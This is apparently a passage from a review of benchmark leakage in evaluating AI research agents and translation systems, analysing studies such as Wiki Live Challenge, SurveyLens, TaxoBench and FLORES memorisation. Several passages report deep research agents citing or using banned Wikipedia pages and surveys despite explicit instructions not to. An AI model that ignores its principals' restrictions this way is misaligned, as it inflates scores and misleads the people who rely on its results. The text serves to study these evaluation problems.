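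But hiding the article from the agent would not solve the problem. Jin and colleagues labelled a question "yes" if the results in that article supported it, even if the answer would not hold in general. An agent that can't see the article can't know which study the label reflects. If it finds a larger, more recent trial that reached the opposite conclusion, it may give the better medical answer and be marked wrong. With open search, PubMedQA therefore mainly tests whether an agent can look things up. To test reasoning with it, testers would have to turn search off and return to the benchmark's main setting, which withholds the conclusion.

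## When the reference is a whole article or survey

In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) trained a model to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from other web pages about the same subject. For each of about 2.3 million articles, they collected the pages it cited and ten Google results for each of its section titles. The article itself was often among the top results, so they removed it, along with "clones", pages that shared too many words with one of its sections. Otherwise, the model could have learned to find the page that matched the reference and repeat it.

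One of their experiments shows how much the score depended on having text close to the reference. The model could read only a small part of the collected pages, so a separate step chose which paragraphs it saw. When this step chose them by the words in the article's title, the model scored 34.2 on ROUGE-L. The score rose to 59.3 in a deliberately unfair version that chose the paragraphs sharing the most word pairs with the article itself. The researchers had already removed the clones, although some copied passages may have survived.

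Christina Sauper and Regina Barzilay had built a similar system in 2009, also using search results. Liu and colleagues point out that Sauper and Barzilay did not claim to have detected clones. On articles about diseases, the 2009 system scored 37 on one version of ROUGE and the 2018 system scored 29. Clones may have raised the 2009 system's score, but the comparison is rough anyway because that system wrote whole articles and the 2018 system wrote only openings.

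Large language models added a second route for leakage because they train on Wikipedia. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) addressed both routes in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, which tests STORM, a system that researches a subject through a search engine and then writes a full article. (They are a different group from the Shao and colleagues who studied retrieval databases.) They chose articles that editors had created or heavily edited after the models' training data ended, and they excluded the target article from the search results. But a heavily edited article may keep passages from its older version, and excluding one page doesn't exclude copies on other sites.

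### Why testers use published documents, and why agents find them

A published survey or a Wikipedia Good Article has already passed a review, lists its sources, and costs nothing. The alternatives are worse in some ways. People hired to write references vary in expertise, and machine-written references tie the score to the kind of report one product generates. DeepResearchBench, for example, uses reports that Gemini Deep Research generated in April 2025, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). Published documents remain common references, and *DRBench Pro* (2026) lists expert reports and Wikipedia among the sources of expected content in current benchmarks.

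*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 678 peer-reviewed surveys. A language model was given the full text of each survey and asked to write a query whose ideal answer would be exactly that survey. The final benchmark has 100 of these queries, and part of the score depends on how many of a report's references also appear in the survey's reference list. This method almost guarantees that the survey is the best result a search could return.

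A person writing an overview of a field would also look for existing surveys first, read the best known, and follow up its references. Benchmark makers often choose well-cited surveys as references, and these are easier to find. An agent's finding the reference source is therefore usually a sign of competent research. Finding a copy of the test on Hugging Face is different, because it would not help an ordinary user.

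Testers therefore have to forbid something that a good researcher would do. Li and colleagues put a cut-off date in every query, partly to stop agents from finding the survey. Models sometimes retrieved the survey despite the date, so the researchers added an instruction not to cite it. An agent can follow that instruction and still read the survey and take references from it. DeepResearch Bench II, which is based on expert-written articles, gives a score of −1 on any item where the supporting sentence cites the blocked article, but this too fails to penalise agents that use the article without citing it.

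Agents can ignore such instructions, so a test that relies on them may miss leakage. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), another benchmark for academic research agents, reports that adding date limits to its prompts raised retrieval accuracy only from 25.18% to 25.27%, and concludes that access to later papers had a negligible effect. But if the agents ignored the limits, accuracy would have stayed about the same even if those papers had a large effect.

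### Wiki Live Challenge

*Wiki Live Challenge* uses 100 recent Good Articles as references and bans systems from using Wikipedia. Whenever a product asked a follow-up question before starting, staff repeated the ban in a fixed reply that ended "Always exclude the search or reading of Wikipedia pages." The table shows how many of each system's statements cited the target page anyway.

| System | Statements citing the target page | Coverage of Wikipedia's facts, after filtering | Writing score |
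|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 33.77% | 29.21% | 27.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 23.35% | 28.83% | 58.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 14.74% | 30.76% | 35.18 |
| Qwen3-Max Deep Research | 4.67% | 22.22% | 25.15 |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 1.13% | 7.08% | 20.67 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 0.83% | 25.12% | 31.08 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 0.09% | 20.96% | 53.62 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 0.00% | 22.97% | 19.13 |
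| Grok Deep Search | 0.00% | 20.73% | 28.38 |

To compute coverage, Wang and colleagues first use a language model to list the statements in the agent's article, each with the web address it cites. They then delete every statement that cites the target Wikipedia page. For each Wikipedia fact, they retrieve the ten most relevant remaining statements and use a model to check whether those statements support the fact.

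This filter catches only copying that the agent acknowledges. Suppose an agent takes a bridge's opening date from Wikipedia and writes "The bridge opened in 1931. It closed after a flood in 1954", with a newspaper citation at the end. The extraction model assigns an uncited statement to the next citation in the text, so it credits both facts to the newspaper and both count. An agent could also read the Wikipedia article, open the sources listed at the bottom, and cite those. Its citations would be correct, but Wikipedia's editors would have found the sources and chosen the facts. In their study of medical benchmarks, Wang and colleagues note that commercial agents return a finished text and a list of web addresses but not the full record of their searches, which makes such use hard to detect.

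The filter can also remove too much. An agent loses credit for a fact if it cites Wikipedia, even though it may have found the same fact in a newspaper if it had no access to Wikipedia. The filtered coverage could therefore be higher or lower than the agent would have achieved without the leak. The researchers did not publish the unfiltered coverage, so readers cannot estimate the inflation, even roughly.

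The three systems that cited the target page most often also have the highest coverage after filtering, at 29% to 31%, compared with 25% for the next highest. Uncited copying would produce this pattern, but so would a thorough search, which finds more facts and is also more likely to reach Wikipedia.

Wang and colleagues argue that access to Wikipedia doesn't guarantee a good article, because Perplexity had a high leakage rate but weak results. This argument fails for the coverage score, where Perplexity came second among the eleven systems they tested even after they had deleted a third of its statements.

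The argument works better for the writing score, for which the paper describes no filter. A judge model compares the agent's article with the Wikipedia article on 39 criteria taken from Wikipedia's guidelines and must pick a winner on each. The score is the percentage of criteria the agent wins. A verbatim copy should win about half, so Perplexity, which scored 27.38, could have scored much higher by copying and evidently did not copy whole articles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.33, which is already better than a copy would do.

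### The SurveyLens audit

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, checked for leakage one report at a time. They had eleven systems write surveys on 100 topics from ten academic disciplines, with a published, well-cited survey as the reference for each topic. This produced 1,062 usable reports. A program flagged every report that mentioned the title of its reference survey in the text or bibliography. The researchers then read the flagged reports and confirmed leakage only when a substantial part of the content was based on that survey.

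They confirmed leakage in 93 of 197 reports from deep research agents (47.21%), 46 of 665 from specialised survey-writing systems (6.92%), and 2 of 200 from plain language models (1.00%). The plain models had no search tool, so those two cases probably came from memory. The figure for deep research agents combines two products with very different rates. Gemini relied on the reference survey in 85 of 99 reports (85.9%), and Qwen in 8 of 98 (8.2%).

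These percentages are shares of whole reports, so they cannot be compared with those from *Wiki Live Challenge*, which are shares of statements. They are also minimum figures. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the audit would miss a report that paraphrased the survey without naming it or copied a different survey on the same topic.

The researchers then removed the 93 leaked reports and recalculated the agents' scores. The table shows two scores for similarity to the human survey, called RA-AlignF1 and τ-MaxSim, and a quality rating from 1 to 5. A dash means the audit gives no separate figure.

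| Reports | Number | RA-AlignF1 | τ-MaxSim | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, all reports | 197 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 3.43 |
| Both agents, leaked reports removed | 104 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, all reports | 98 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 3.15 |
| Qwen, leaked reports removed | 90 | – | – | 3.15 |
| Gemini, all reports | 99 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 3.71 |
| Gemini, leaked reports removed | 14 | – | – | 3.66 |
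| Plain language models | 200 | 0.13 | 0.36 | – |
| Survey-writing systems | 665 | 0.10 | 0.26 | – |

### Why the alignment score barely moved

RA-AlignF1 splits each survey into entries, which are its section titles, section texts and reference titles, and scores each kind separately. Two entries match if their similarity in meaning, as measured by a neural network, is at least 0.95 out of 1. Each entry can match only one entry in the other survey. The score is then

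RA-AlignF1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P = (sum of the weights of the matched entries) / m and R = (number of matches) / n

Here m is the number of entries in the system's survey and n is the number in the human one. Each entry has weight e^(−s), where s is its highest similarity to any other entry in the system's survey, so repetitive text gets less weight.

Several features limit what an agent can gain by copying. If it repeats a copied passage in three sections, only one of them counts. A reworded passage with a similarity of 0.94 earns nothing. The agents' reports also had only about a fifth to a third as many words as the human surveys, which limits how much of a survey they could copy. If an agent copies 10 of a human survey's 40 sections exactly and writes nothing else, R is 0.25. If s is 0.7 for every section, P is about 0.50, and the score for section texts is only 0.33.

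One-to-one matching only prevents an agent from earning credit twice for the same passage. An agent that copied every section once would still earn credit for all of them, so Guo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the matching makes the score robust to leakage. A complete copy of the human survey would score at least 0.54, even with the heaviest penalty for repetition. Gemini averaged 0.15 while relying on the reference survey in 86% of its reports, so it can't often have copied whole surveys. It probably took ideas, facts and references and put them in its own words, and this score mostly doesn't measure that kind of reuse.

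Even the small change from 0.15 to 0.14 may not come from leakage. Removing the leaked reports left 90 from Qwen and only 14 from Gemini. If each system had kept its original average, the new mix alone would give 0.14 on RA-AlignF1 and 0.36 on τ-MaxSim, compared with the published 0.14 and 0.35. The apparent improvement in τ-MaxSim therefore probably comes from having fewer reports from Gemini, which scored lower on it.

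The published τ-MaxSim scores also don't fit the metric's stated definition. τ-MaxSim averages the amount by which each entry's similarity to the closest human-written entry exceeds a threshold. With the stated threshold of 0.95, the score can't exceed 0.05, but the published averages are around 0.3. The researchers must have rescaled the score or used another threshold.

### Fourteen clean reports from Gemini

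The quality rating comes from a judge model that applies criteria for each discipline and doesn't see the reference survey. Leakage can't raise this rating through matching, but it can if the borrowed material improves the report. Removing eight reports didn't change Qwen's rating. For Gemini, where leakage was common enough to matter, the rating fell from 3.71 to 3.66.

That small fall is weak evidence that leakage had little effect, because it is based on 14 reports from six of the ten disciplines. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap of about 0.06 between Gemini's leaked and clean reports has a margin of error of about 0.28, so leakage could have raised the ratings by a third of a point or not at all. The 14 topics may also be unusual, for example because their surveys were harder to find. Another table in the same paper gives Gemini's rating for all its reports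 as 3.66, so calculating the average differently changes it as much as removing 85 reports does.

Guo and colleagues recommend relying more on the combined rating for both agents, which fell by only 0.02 before rounding. But the combined rating for the clean reports equals the unweighted average of the two systems' ratings, so Gemini's 14 reports count as much as Qwen's 90. The combined rating is no more reliable as evidence about Gemini. Gemini kept first place for content with 4.32, against 4.30 for the plain Qwen model, but that lead is meaningless with so few reports.

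### Finding a survey without copying its references

A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily inflate scores much, as with Gemini's 60 leaked exam questions. With surveys, an agent can also find the source but use it poorly.

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to find the papers that experts had cited in 72 surveys, which averaged 354.5 citations each. The agents listed the source survey 119 times over 504 runs. Qwen accounted for 77 of these, more than its 72 runs, so the figure seems to count retrievals rather than runs. Gemini listed the source survey only 8 times, which reverses the ranking of Qwen and Gemini in *SurveyLens*.

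The researchers removed the 119 retrievals and found that recall, the share of the experts' papers that an agent found, did not change. Removing them could not have changed recall, because a survey doesn't appear in its own list of references. The check doesn't show whether the agents copied that list after finding the survey.

The recall scores are better evidence. Qwen found only 4.35% of the experts' papers, so leakage can't have added more than 4.35 points, however often it had the survey. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92% and listed the source survey only four times. Similarly, in *ReportBench*, 38.5% of the references in OpenAI's reports and 14.5% of those in Gemini's appeared in the source survey. An agent that took all its references from the survey would have scored close to 100%.

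This could change quickly, because copying a reference list is easy for an agent that can open the survey. When Zhang and colleagues tested three newer agents, they guarded against this by replacing each survey's title with a neutral description of the topic and telling the agents not to copy existing surveys. Recall ranged from 20.89% to 25.14%, but the agent with the highest recall listed an average of 171 papers per survey, compared with o3's 35. Since the agents and the prompts changed together, these results can't show how much the newer agents would have gained from the original titles.

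## What a gain confined to one language shows

A multilingual benchmark can leak in one language and not in the others. FLORES has the same sentences in more than 200 languages, but different people translated them, and copies may be easier to find in some languages. Goyal and colleagues found copying from translation engines, which was possible only in languages that an engine covers. The effect of a leak also depends on how well the system handles the language. A leak has almost no effect in a language that the system barely knows, but among the languages it knows, Kocyigit and colleagues found a larger effect for language pairs that it translated less well.

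Leakage is one possible explanation when a new system improves a lot in one language and little in the rest. It is rarely the only one, because a genuine improvement also helps some languages more than others.

### Testing whether one gain stands out

The difference in differences, used above to compare Cantonese test sets, also works for languages:

D = (N_L − O_L) − average of (N_k − O_k)

N is the new system's score, O the old system's score, L the language under suspicion, and k each comparison language. If the new system gains 6 points in L and an average of 2 points in the others, D is 6 − 2 = 4. As in the Cantonese study, D measures inflation only if the gains would otherwise have been equal. It also can't detect a leak that raises scores in every language by the same amount. This could well happen with FLORES, because anyone who finds a copy in one language may well find the others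 with it.

D could be large simply because of which sentences are in the test. Testers can check this with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test set many times. For the 997 sentences in the development part of FLORES, which come from 281 articles, it would work as follows:

1. Draw 281 articles at random, allowing repeats, and take all their test sentences.
2. Score both systems on those sentences in every language.
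3. Compute D.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% interval for D.

Drawing whole articles is safer than drawing single sentences because sentences from one article share names and vocabulary, so a system tends to get them right or wrong together. Using the same draw for every system and language keeps the comparison paired, so an unusually easy draw affects all the scores and its effect largely cancels out.

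People usually run such a test after noticing that one language gained the most, which makes a chance result more likely to look significant. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With five languages, a p-value of 0.02 for the largest gap becomes 0.10, which is no longer significant. The correction has to count every language the tester could have picked.

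The bootstrap also doesn't account for chance in building the system, because it only resamples sentences. If training is partly random, a system trained a second time could gain most in a different language, and only repeated training runs can show whether it would.

### Points are not equal units

D subtracts points in one language from points in another, although they are not worth the same. When a language uses one long word for what English says in four, BLEU has fewer words to match, and each is harder to match. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* that BLEU and similar metrics can be poor measures of quality in languages with many word forms or no standard spelling. chrF is less affected. Goyal and colleagues proposed a version of BLEU that uses one shared tool to split text in every language into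 pieces, so it also works for languages written without spaces. This makes the counting uniform, but one point can still represent a different amount of improvement in each language.

In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) scored the same Czech translations against four human references. The average BLEU score ranged from 24.2 to 37.1 depending only on the reference. FLORES has one reference per language, and the translators differ between languages, so some of the differences in scores between languages will come from the translators.

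Human ratings don't provide a common unit either. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) treats ratings from the WMT translation competition as not comparable across language pairs and analyses each pair separately.

Testers can at least check whether a language still stands out when they express its gain as a percentage of the old score, or of the gap between the old score and 100. Comparing two test sets in the same language removes part of the problem, but often there is no second set. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 242 datasets and found that 48 of 219 languages appear in only one dataset.

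### Context training on FLORES+

Huang, Kuncoro and colleagues (2026), in *Context Training with Active Information Seeking*, report gains that differ widely between languages. Their method improves a language model without changing its weights. One model translates some training sentences. A second model, the optimizer, then edits a collection of notes based on the results, such as grammar rules, word lists and example translations, which the translating model can use. In the version with web search, the optimizer can also search Wikipedia and open web pages, but the translating model can't.

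The researchers chose five languages that Gemini 2.5 Flash translated poorly: Buginese (Indonesia), Magahi (India), Kikuyu (Kenya), Chokwe (mainly Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and Southwestern Dinka (South Sudan). For each language, they used 128 sentences for training, 64 for validation and 997 others for testing. The training and test sentences came from parts of FLORES+ that share no articles.

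Adding search to the usual procedure, which repeatedly revises one set of notes, lowered the score in four of the five languages. The optimizer added unhelpful material and could not recover. A branching procedure solved this by trying several revisions at once and keeping those that scored best on the validation sentences. The table shows scores on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts single words and word pairs.

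| Language | No notes | Best method without search | Branching without search | Branching with search | Gain over best method | Gain over branching without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buginese | 28.83 | 32.84 | 32.68 | 33.74 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Magahi | 44.86 | 47.83 | 46.55 | 50.52 | 2.69 | 3.97 |
| Kikuyu | 34.43 | 37.17 | 36.46 | 39.73 | 2.56 | 3.27 |
| Chokwe | 17.83 | 24.49 | 22.47 | 26.25 | 1.76 | 3.78 |
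| Dinka | 5.62 | 18.41 | 18.41 | 22.46 | 4.05 | 4.05 |

The average gain over the best single method without search is 2.57 points. The paper's text gives 4.14, but that is the lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model run without notes.

Dinka's gain over the best method is 4.05, and the other four languages average 1.98, so D is 2.07. This is not unusual for the largest of five gains. Dinka's is 1.4 standard deviations above the average of the five, and the largest of five random values from a normal distribution is typically about 1.2 above. Dinka's lead also depends on how the gain is measured. As a percentage of the old score, Dinka gained 22% and the others 3% to 7%. As a share of the distance to 100, Magahi comes first with 5.2%, just ahead of Dinka with 5.0%.

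The choice of baseline matters even more. The best method without search varies by language, so comparing against it mixes the effect of search with the effect of the training procedure. The last column compares branching with and without search. Four of the five gains in that column lie between 3.3 and 4.1, while Buginese gained unusually little.

Huang and colleagues then gave the same notes to a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, in two of the languages. The gain over the best notes made without search was again 0.90 for Buginese but rose to 5.32 for Magahi. This makes D 4.42, the largest gap in the study. With only two languages, though, D doesn't show whether the gain is unusually high in Magahi or unusually low in Buginese. The first experiment suggests that Buginese accounts for at least part of the gap.

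### Leakage or better notes?

FLORES+ is public, so the optimizer could have opened a page with test sentences and saved them in the notes. For a language with little text online, FLORES may be one of the few collections of translated sentences that a search can find. But several causes other than leakage would also produce uneven gains across languages.

One possible explanation is the quality of what is available online. A good grammar or dictionary may exist for one language and not for another, and a useful page helps with every sentence. Another is similarity to a language the models already handle well. Magahi is close to Hindi and uses the same script, so a few rules about word endings and spelling could correct a lot of text at once. Consistent with this, notes made without any search raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by up to 4.0 points in Magahi and only 1.2 in Buginese, so Magahi seems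 to benefit more from notes of any kind. A stronger model may also make better use of the same notes, which could explain why the Magahi gain grew.

A low starting score, as in Dinka, doesn't show whether a gain came from good notes or from leakage. It leaves a lot of room for good notes to help, but Kocyigit and colleagues found that leakage also has more effect where a model is weak.

By the inflation formula, verbatim copying alone would have to cover about 50 of the 997 test sentences to explain the gain in Dinka, and about 100 to explain the gain in Magahi on Gemini 3 Flash. Copying on that scale should be easy to find in the notes. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to compare test items with the notes and found no leaked pairs.

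Their screen is well suited to the main risk, because FLORES translations out of English were not on the web before the benchmark was released, so any leaked reference would probably be a direct copy. The screen had two limits. The judge model rated overlap from 0 to 5 but flagged an item only at 5, when the original sentence or its reference appeared almost word for word, so a close paraphrase scored 4 and passed. The paper also describes the screen as a check on the few notes that helped with nearly every sentence. It doesn't make clear whether the screen covered the many notes that helped with only a few sentences each, where a stray test pair would have its effect. An exact text search of all the notes would show with little effort whether any contain a copied test pair, and a rerun with copies of FLORES blocked would test whether the gain depends on them.

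These results give no good reason to suspect leakage. Four of the five languages gained about the same amount from search, the screen found nothing, and ordinary differences between the languages can explain why the fifth differed.

### Leakage that follows the target language

In translation, testers can look for a more specific pattern than a gain in one language by arranging the scores in a grid, with a row for each source language and a column for each target language. If a system has become better at understanding Tamil, the Tamil row should rise. If it has memorised the Tamil references, the Tamil column should rise instead, even for source languages it barely understands.

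Tan and colleagues found the column pattern in Bloomz, whose training data included FLORES, and then deliberately reproduced it in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the model on FLORES sentences translated between English and ten other languages, in both directions, until it had thoroughly memorised them. Then they tested it on every pair among the eleven languages, including pairs it had not trained on, such as German to Tamil.

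Most of these unseen pairs gained, by up to 16 BLEU points, except for translations into Vietnamese and Swahili, which mostly got worse. Translations from those two languages behaved like the others, which is further evidence that the effect depends on the target text. Scores on COMET, which is more sensitive to meaning, fell for every pair except those into Maori and Xhosa, which were probably already too poor to fall further. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model recited some sentences exactly and translated the rest worse than before. Better translation would not easily explain a rise in BLEU together with a fall in COMET.

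A tester can't rule out leakage by choosing a language pair that the model hasn't trained on, because a model that memorised a reference alongside one source language can reproduce it when translating from another.

The source sentence doesn't have to match the original exactly either. Tan and colleagues gave Bloomz Vietnamese sentences that another model had translated from the Portuguese version of FLORES. These sentences scored only 31 BLEU against the original Vietnamese, but Bloomz's Tamil output still scored 79. Paraphrases were much closer to the original, at 63 BLEU, yet the output from them scored lower, at 62. The researchers noticed that the reworded sentences usually kept the same names, and suspected that the names helped trigger the memorized text.

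To test this, they replaced people, places and other named entities in about 640 sentences and scored the output against the original references. Replacing one entity per sentence lowered Bloomz's BLEU by 5 to 10 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 10 to 20. Llama, which had no known exposure to FLORES, also lost about 5 and 10 points in the same two tests, because a correct translation contains the new name while the reference still has the old one. Only Bloomz's additional loss can be evidence of memorization, and even that is uncertain because Bloomz started with much higher scores and so had more points to lose.

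The researchers recommend this replacement as a way to detect memorisation, but it needs a clean model for comparison. A more direct sign would be output that contains the old name when the source sentence has the new one, since nothing in that sentence would lead a system to produce the old name.

Other tests for memorisation are hard to compare between languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues used STAMP, which checks whether a model does better on the original items than on paraphrases of them. On FLORES, it flagged only 1.2% of model-language pairs, although earlier studies with other methods had flagged all seven models they tested. A language model has to write the paraphrases, and it does so less reliably in languages with little data. A low reading in such a language may therefore mean that the test missed memorisation.

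### When only the reference changes

A score can also rise in one language because of how people made the references there. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) studied a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators had independently marked nearly every text, and the company's process then chose a reference. An expert had also marked about a tenth of the texts from scratch. This left 2,628 texts with two defensible references each.

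The researchers scored each annotator's work against both references as if it were a system's output. They used F1, which combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of correct items that the annotator marked. An item counted as correct only if its start, end and type all matched.

| Output scored | Company's reference | Expert's reference | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
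| Annotator A, all languages | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 | 3.23 to 6.27 |
| Annotator B, all languages | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 | 0.26 to 3.37 |
| Annotator A, Hindi | 90.29 | 82.74 | 7.55 | 4.90 to 10.91 |
| Annotator A, Swedish | 89.54 | 88.76 | 0.78 | −7.42 to 6.58 |

The annotators' work was the same in both columns, so only the choice of reference can explain the changes. The main cause was an undocumented default. When the annotators disagreed and nobody reviewed the text again, the process kept annotator A's version in 98.7% of cases. The company's reference was therefore often a copy of the output being scored. A system trained to mark texts as annotator A did would score higher for the same reason, without being any better at the task.

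The process also differed between languages. A third person looked at 61% of the Hindi texts but only 25% of the Polish ones, and the records contain no reason for the difference. The expert's reference was also more neutral in some languages than in others. In Swedish it also agreed more often with annotator A, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues argue that this is why changing the reference made so little difference there.

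That explanation is plausible, but the Swedish result is so uncertain that there may be no difference to explain. Its interval includes changes almost as large as the one in Hindi. The difference between the languages is 6.8 points, with a margin of error of about 7.6 points, judging roughly from the two intervals. The study shows that references can move a score by several points, but it does not show that the effect differs between Swedish and Hindi.

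The researchers also tested whether the choice of reference changed annotator A's lead over annotator B. They subtracted A's lead on the expert's reference from its lead on the company's, which is a difference in differences with references in place of languages. The result was 2.95 points overall, with an interval of 1.97 to 3.87. In Hindi, A led by 3.97 points on one reference and trailed by 1.30 on the other. The change is significant, but the 1.30-point deficit alone is not.

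In Swedish, A's lead changed by 3.53 points, with an interval of 0.80 to 6.58. This looks significant on its own, but the p-value was 0.08 after Holm's correction for all 14 tests in the study.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues also found that A's lead changed by only 0.10 points on the 135 texts where the company's reference copied neither annotator. This is what we would expect if copying caused the effect, but the interval ran from −2.81 to 2.94. The outputs also came from people who had the same guidelines, so the effect may differ in size for AI systems.

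### References edited from machine translations

Translators often start from a machine translation and correct it, which is called post-editing. The result can be a good translation, but it keeps much of the machine's wording and sentence structure. If it serves as a reference, it favours the system that produced the draft, as the copied FLORES translations would have. Systems that produce similar text should benefit too, such as a later version of the same engine or a model trained on its output.

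The organisers of the 2020 WMT competition had forbidden translators to post-edit machine output when producing references. In *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021) suspected that the agency behind the Czech references had done so anyway, because Online-B, an anonymous online engine, had scored higher than the system that human judges preferred. The agency later admitted to post-editing. The researchers paid for two new translations of the whole test, which allowed them to measure directly the advantage Online-B had gained from the original references.

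| Measure | Online-B | Best system according to judges | Online-B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, official reference | 41.11 | 35.88 | 5.23 |
| BLEU, first new reference | 31.08 | 36.50 | −5.42 |
| BLEU, second new reference | 26.39 | 30.17 | −3.78 |
| Average human rating (0–100) | 70.5 | 82.8 | −12.3 |

A high-quality reference can still favor one system. Online-B's lead is 9 to 11 points larger on the official reference than on the new ones, even though judges rated the official reference 8.17 out of 10 for overall quality, compared with 5.62 for Online-B's unedited output.

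Kloudová and colleagues also describe a check that needs no new translations. For each document, they subtracted the other system's BLEU score from Online-B's, using the official reference for both. Online-B scored higher on 104 of the 130 documents. The reference contained some of Online-B's mistakes, such as the spelling "Endeavour" for a company called Endeavor. In the three documents where Online-B scored lowest relative to the other system, its output was poor, and the translator may have started from scratch.

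The bias comes from using a draft produced by a system that is also being tested, or by a related system. Correcting a draft isn't harmful in itself. Zouhar and Bojar found that automatic scores usually agreed slightly better with human ratings after translators revised references that people had written.

### References written by machines

Ten language pairs in the 2026 WMT competition had no human references. Kanojia and colleagues built substitute references for these pairs and six others. Seven models translated each document under up to five sets of instructions. Metrics that don't use a reference then scored the translations, and a program picked one for each document. GPT-5.5 edited a few of the weakest choices.

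The machine-made references worked well for ranking whole systems. On 1,363 passages that also had a human translation, the researchers ranked 30 systems by chrF and compared the rankings with human ratings. Agreement was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones, where 1 means identical rankings. Across all 16 pairs, agreement was 0.63, though that figure comes from different passages and 38 systems.

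GPT-5.5 had written 23% of the references, and it came first on chrF with 64.0, but human judges ranked it eighth. Kanojia and colleagues point to this as a sign of circularity. Part of the gap between the two rankings may have other causes, since chrF and human judges also disagree about systems that contributed nothing to the references. Comparing GPT-5.5's chrF lead on the documents it wrote references for with its lead on the others would help show how much of the gap comes from circularity.

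An early version of the selection program chose some references in the wrong language because the metrics gave high scores to fluent text even when its language was wrong. The errors were concentrated in a few languages. Of the 198 documents in each language, the program picked the wrong language for 54 in Kazakh (mostly Russian), 63 in Belarusian (mostly Ukrainian) and 14 in Armenian. Those references would have raised the Kazakh score of a system that wrongly answered in Russian and lowered the score of one that wrote correct Kazakh.

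The researchers fixed this by subtracting points from any candidate that a language detector identified as being in the wrong language, and the detector found none in the wrong language in the final set. The references may still be weaker in these three languages, because for some documents none of the 26 candidates was trustworthy. Kanojia and colleagues published the origin of every reference, so testers can exclude those written by a particular model and rescore related models.

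## How overlap with the source is measured

Every leakage rate depends on a rule for deciding when two texts match, and the same pair can match under one rule but not another. What a match means also depends on what testers compare the reference with.

| Reference compared with | What a match establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model could have learned the text | Whether it remembers the text, and whether its score rose |
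| Pages retrieved during the test | The agent had the text available | Whether it used the text |
| The system's output | The system produced the same wording | Where the wording came from |

If an agent opened a page containing the reference and its output repeats an unusual phrase from that page, the agent probably copied the phrase. Either finding alone is much weaker evidence.

### Shared word sequences

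The most common detectors look for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Singh and colleagues compared four ways of turning the matches into a score between 0 and 1:

- the share of the test item's n-grams that occur in the training data
- the share of the item's tokens that lie inside a matching n-gram
- the share of tokens inside matches of at least n tokens, after extending each match as far as it goes and tolerating a few mismatches
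- the share of tokens inside the single longest match

Measuring overlap by the longest match worked best overall. It detected a significant effect on scores for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three methods. One reason is that the other methods add up stock phrases, such as "to make every square inch of the", even when they come from unrelated documents. On HellaSwag, however, counting all the matches worked better.

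A small n picks up common phrases, while a large n misses edited copies, because one changed word breaks up to n sequences. Singh and colleagues tried values from 8 to 20 tokens, and 8 was best for nearly every benchmark. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) concludes that a reasonable n depends on the length of the test items. *Latxa* (2024), which introduces a language model for Basque, reports the longest matches instead of using a fixed cut-off. It warns that matches of one to five words are usually frequent word combinations.

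The right threshold also varies. Singh and colleagues got the clearest results for the longest-match score with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.23. Kocyigit and colleagues used the same kind of score to clean their translation test sets but flagged a sentence only above 0.7. A higher threshold makes some sense for translation because the sentences are short. The shortest match they looked for was 8 tokens, which gives a score of 0.4 in a 20-token sentence. But a sentence with half its text in the training data would have stayed in their cleaned test set.

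Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used characters instead of words. They took a 50-character string starting at each word of a test item and searched for it in up to 17 terabytes of text at a time:

score = (number of strings found in the corpus) / (number of strings in the item)

Items with less than 20% overlap were classed as clean, those from 20% to 80% as suspicious, and those at 80% or more as dirty. A language model then sorted the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. Only 1% to 3% were coincidences, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which turned up in an unrelated dialogue. But many of the other documents contained the question without its answer. In a web crawl from early 2025, only 64% of the dirty items appeared with their answers. The detector is therefore very accurate at finding copied questions but much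 less accurate at finding leaked answers.

Xu and colleagues searched for exact, case-sensitive matches, so small differences in the text could hide a match. They flagged 40.1% of the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark built from Wikipedia, when they searched a large filtered web corpus, but only 2.8% when they searched the Pile, which includes Wikipedia. This suggests that the search often missed matches, probably because the articles were later edited or the formatting differed.

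### The longest shared passage

Wang and colleagues, in their study of medical benchmarks, compared each question with the pages that the agent opened. They looked for the longest unbroken string that the two have in common:

score = (length of the longest common substring) / (length of the question)

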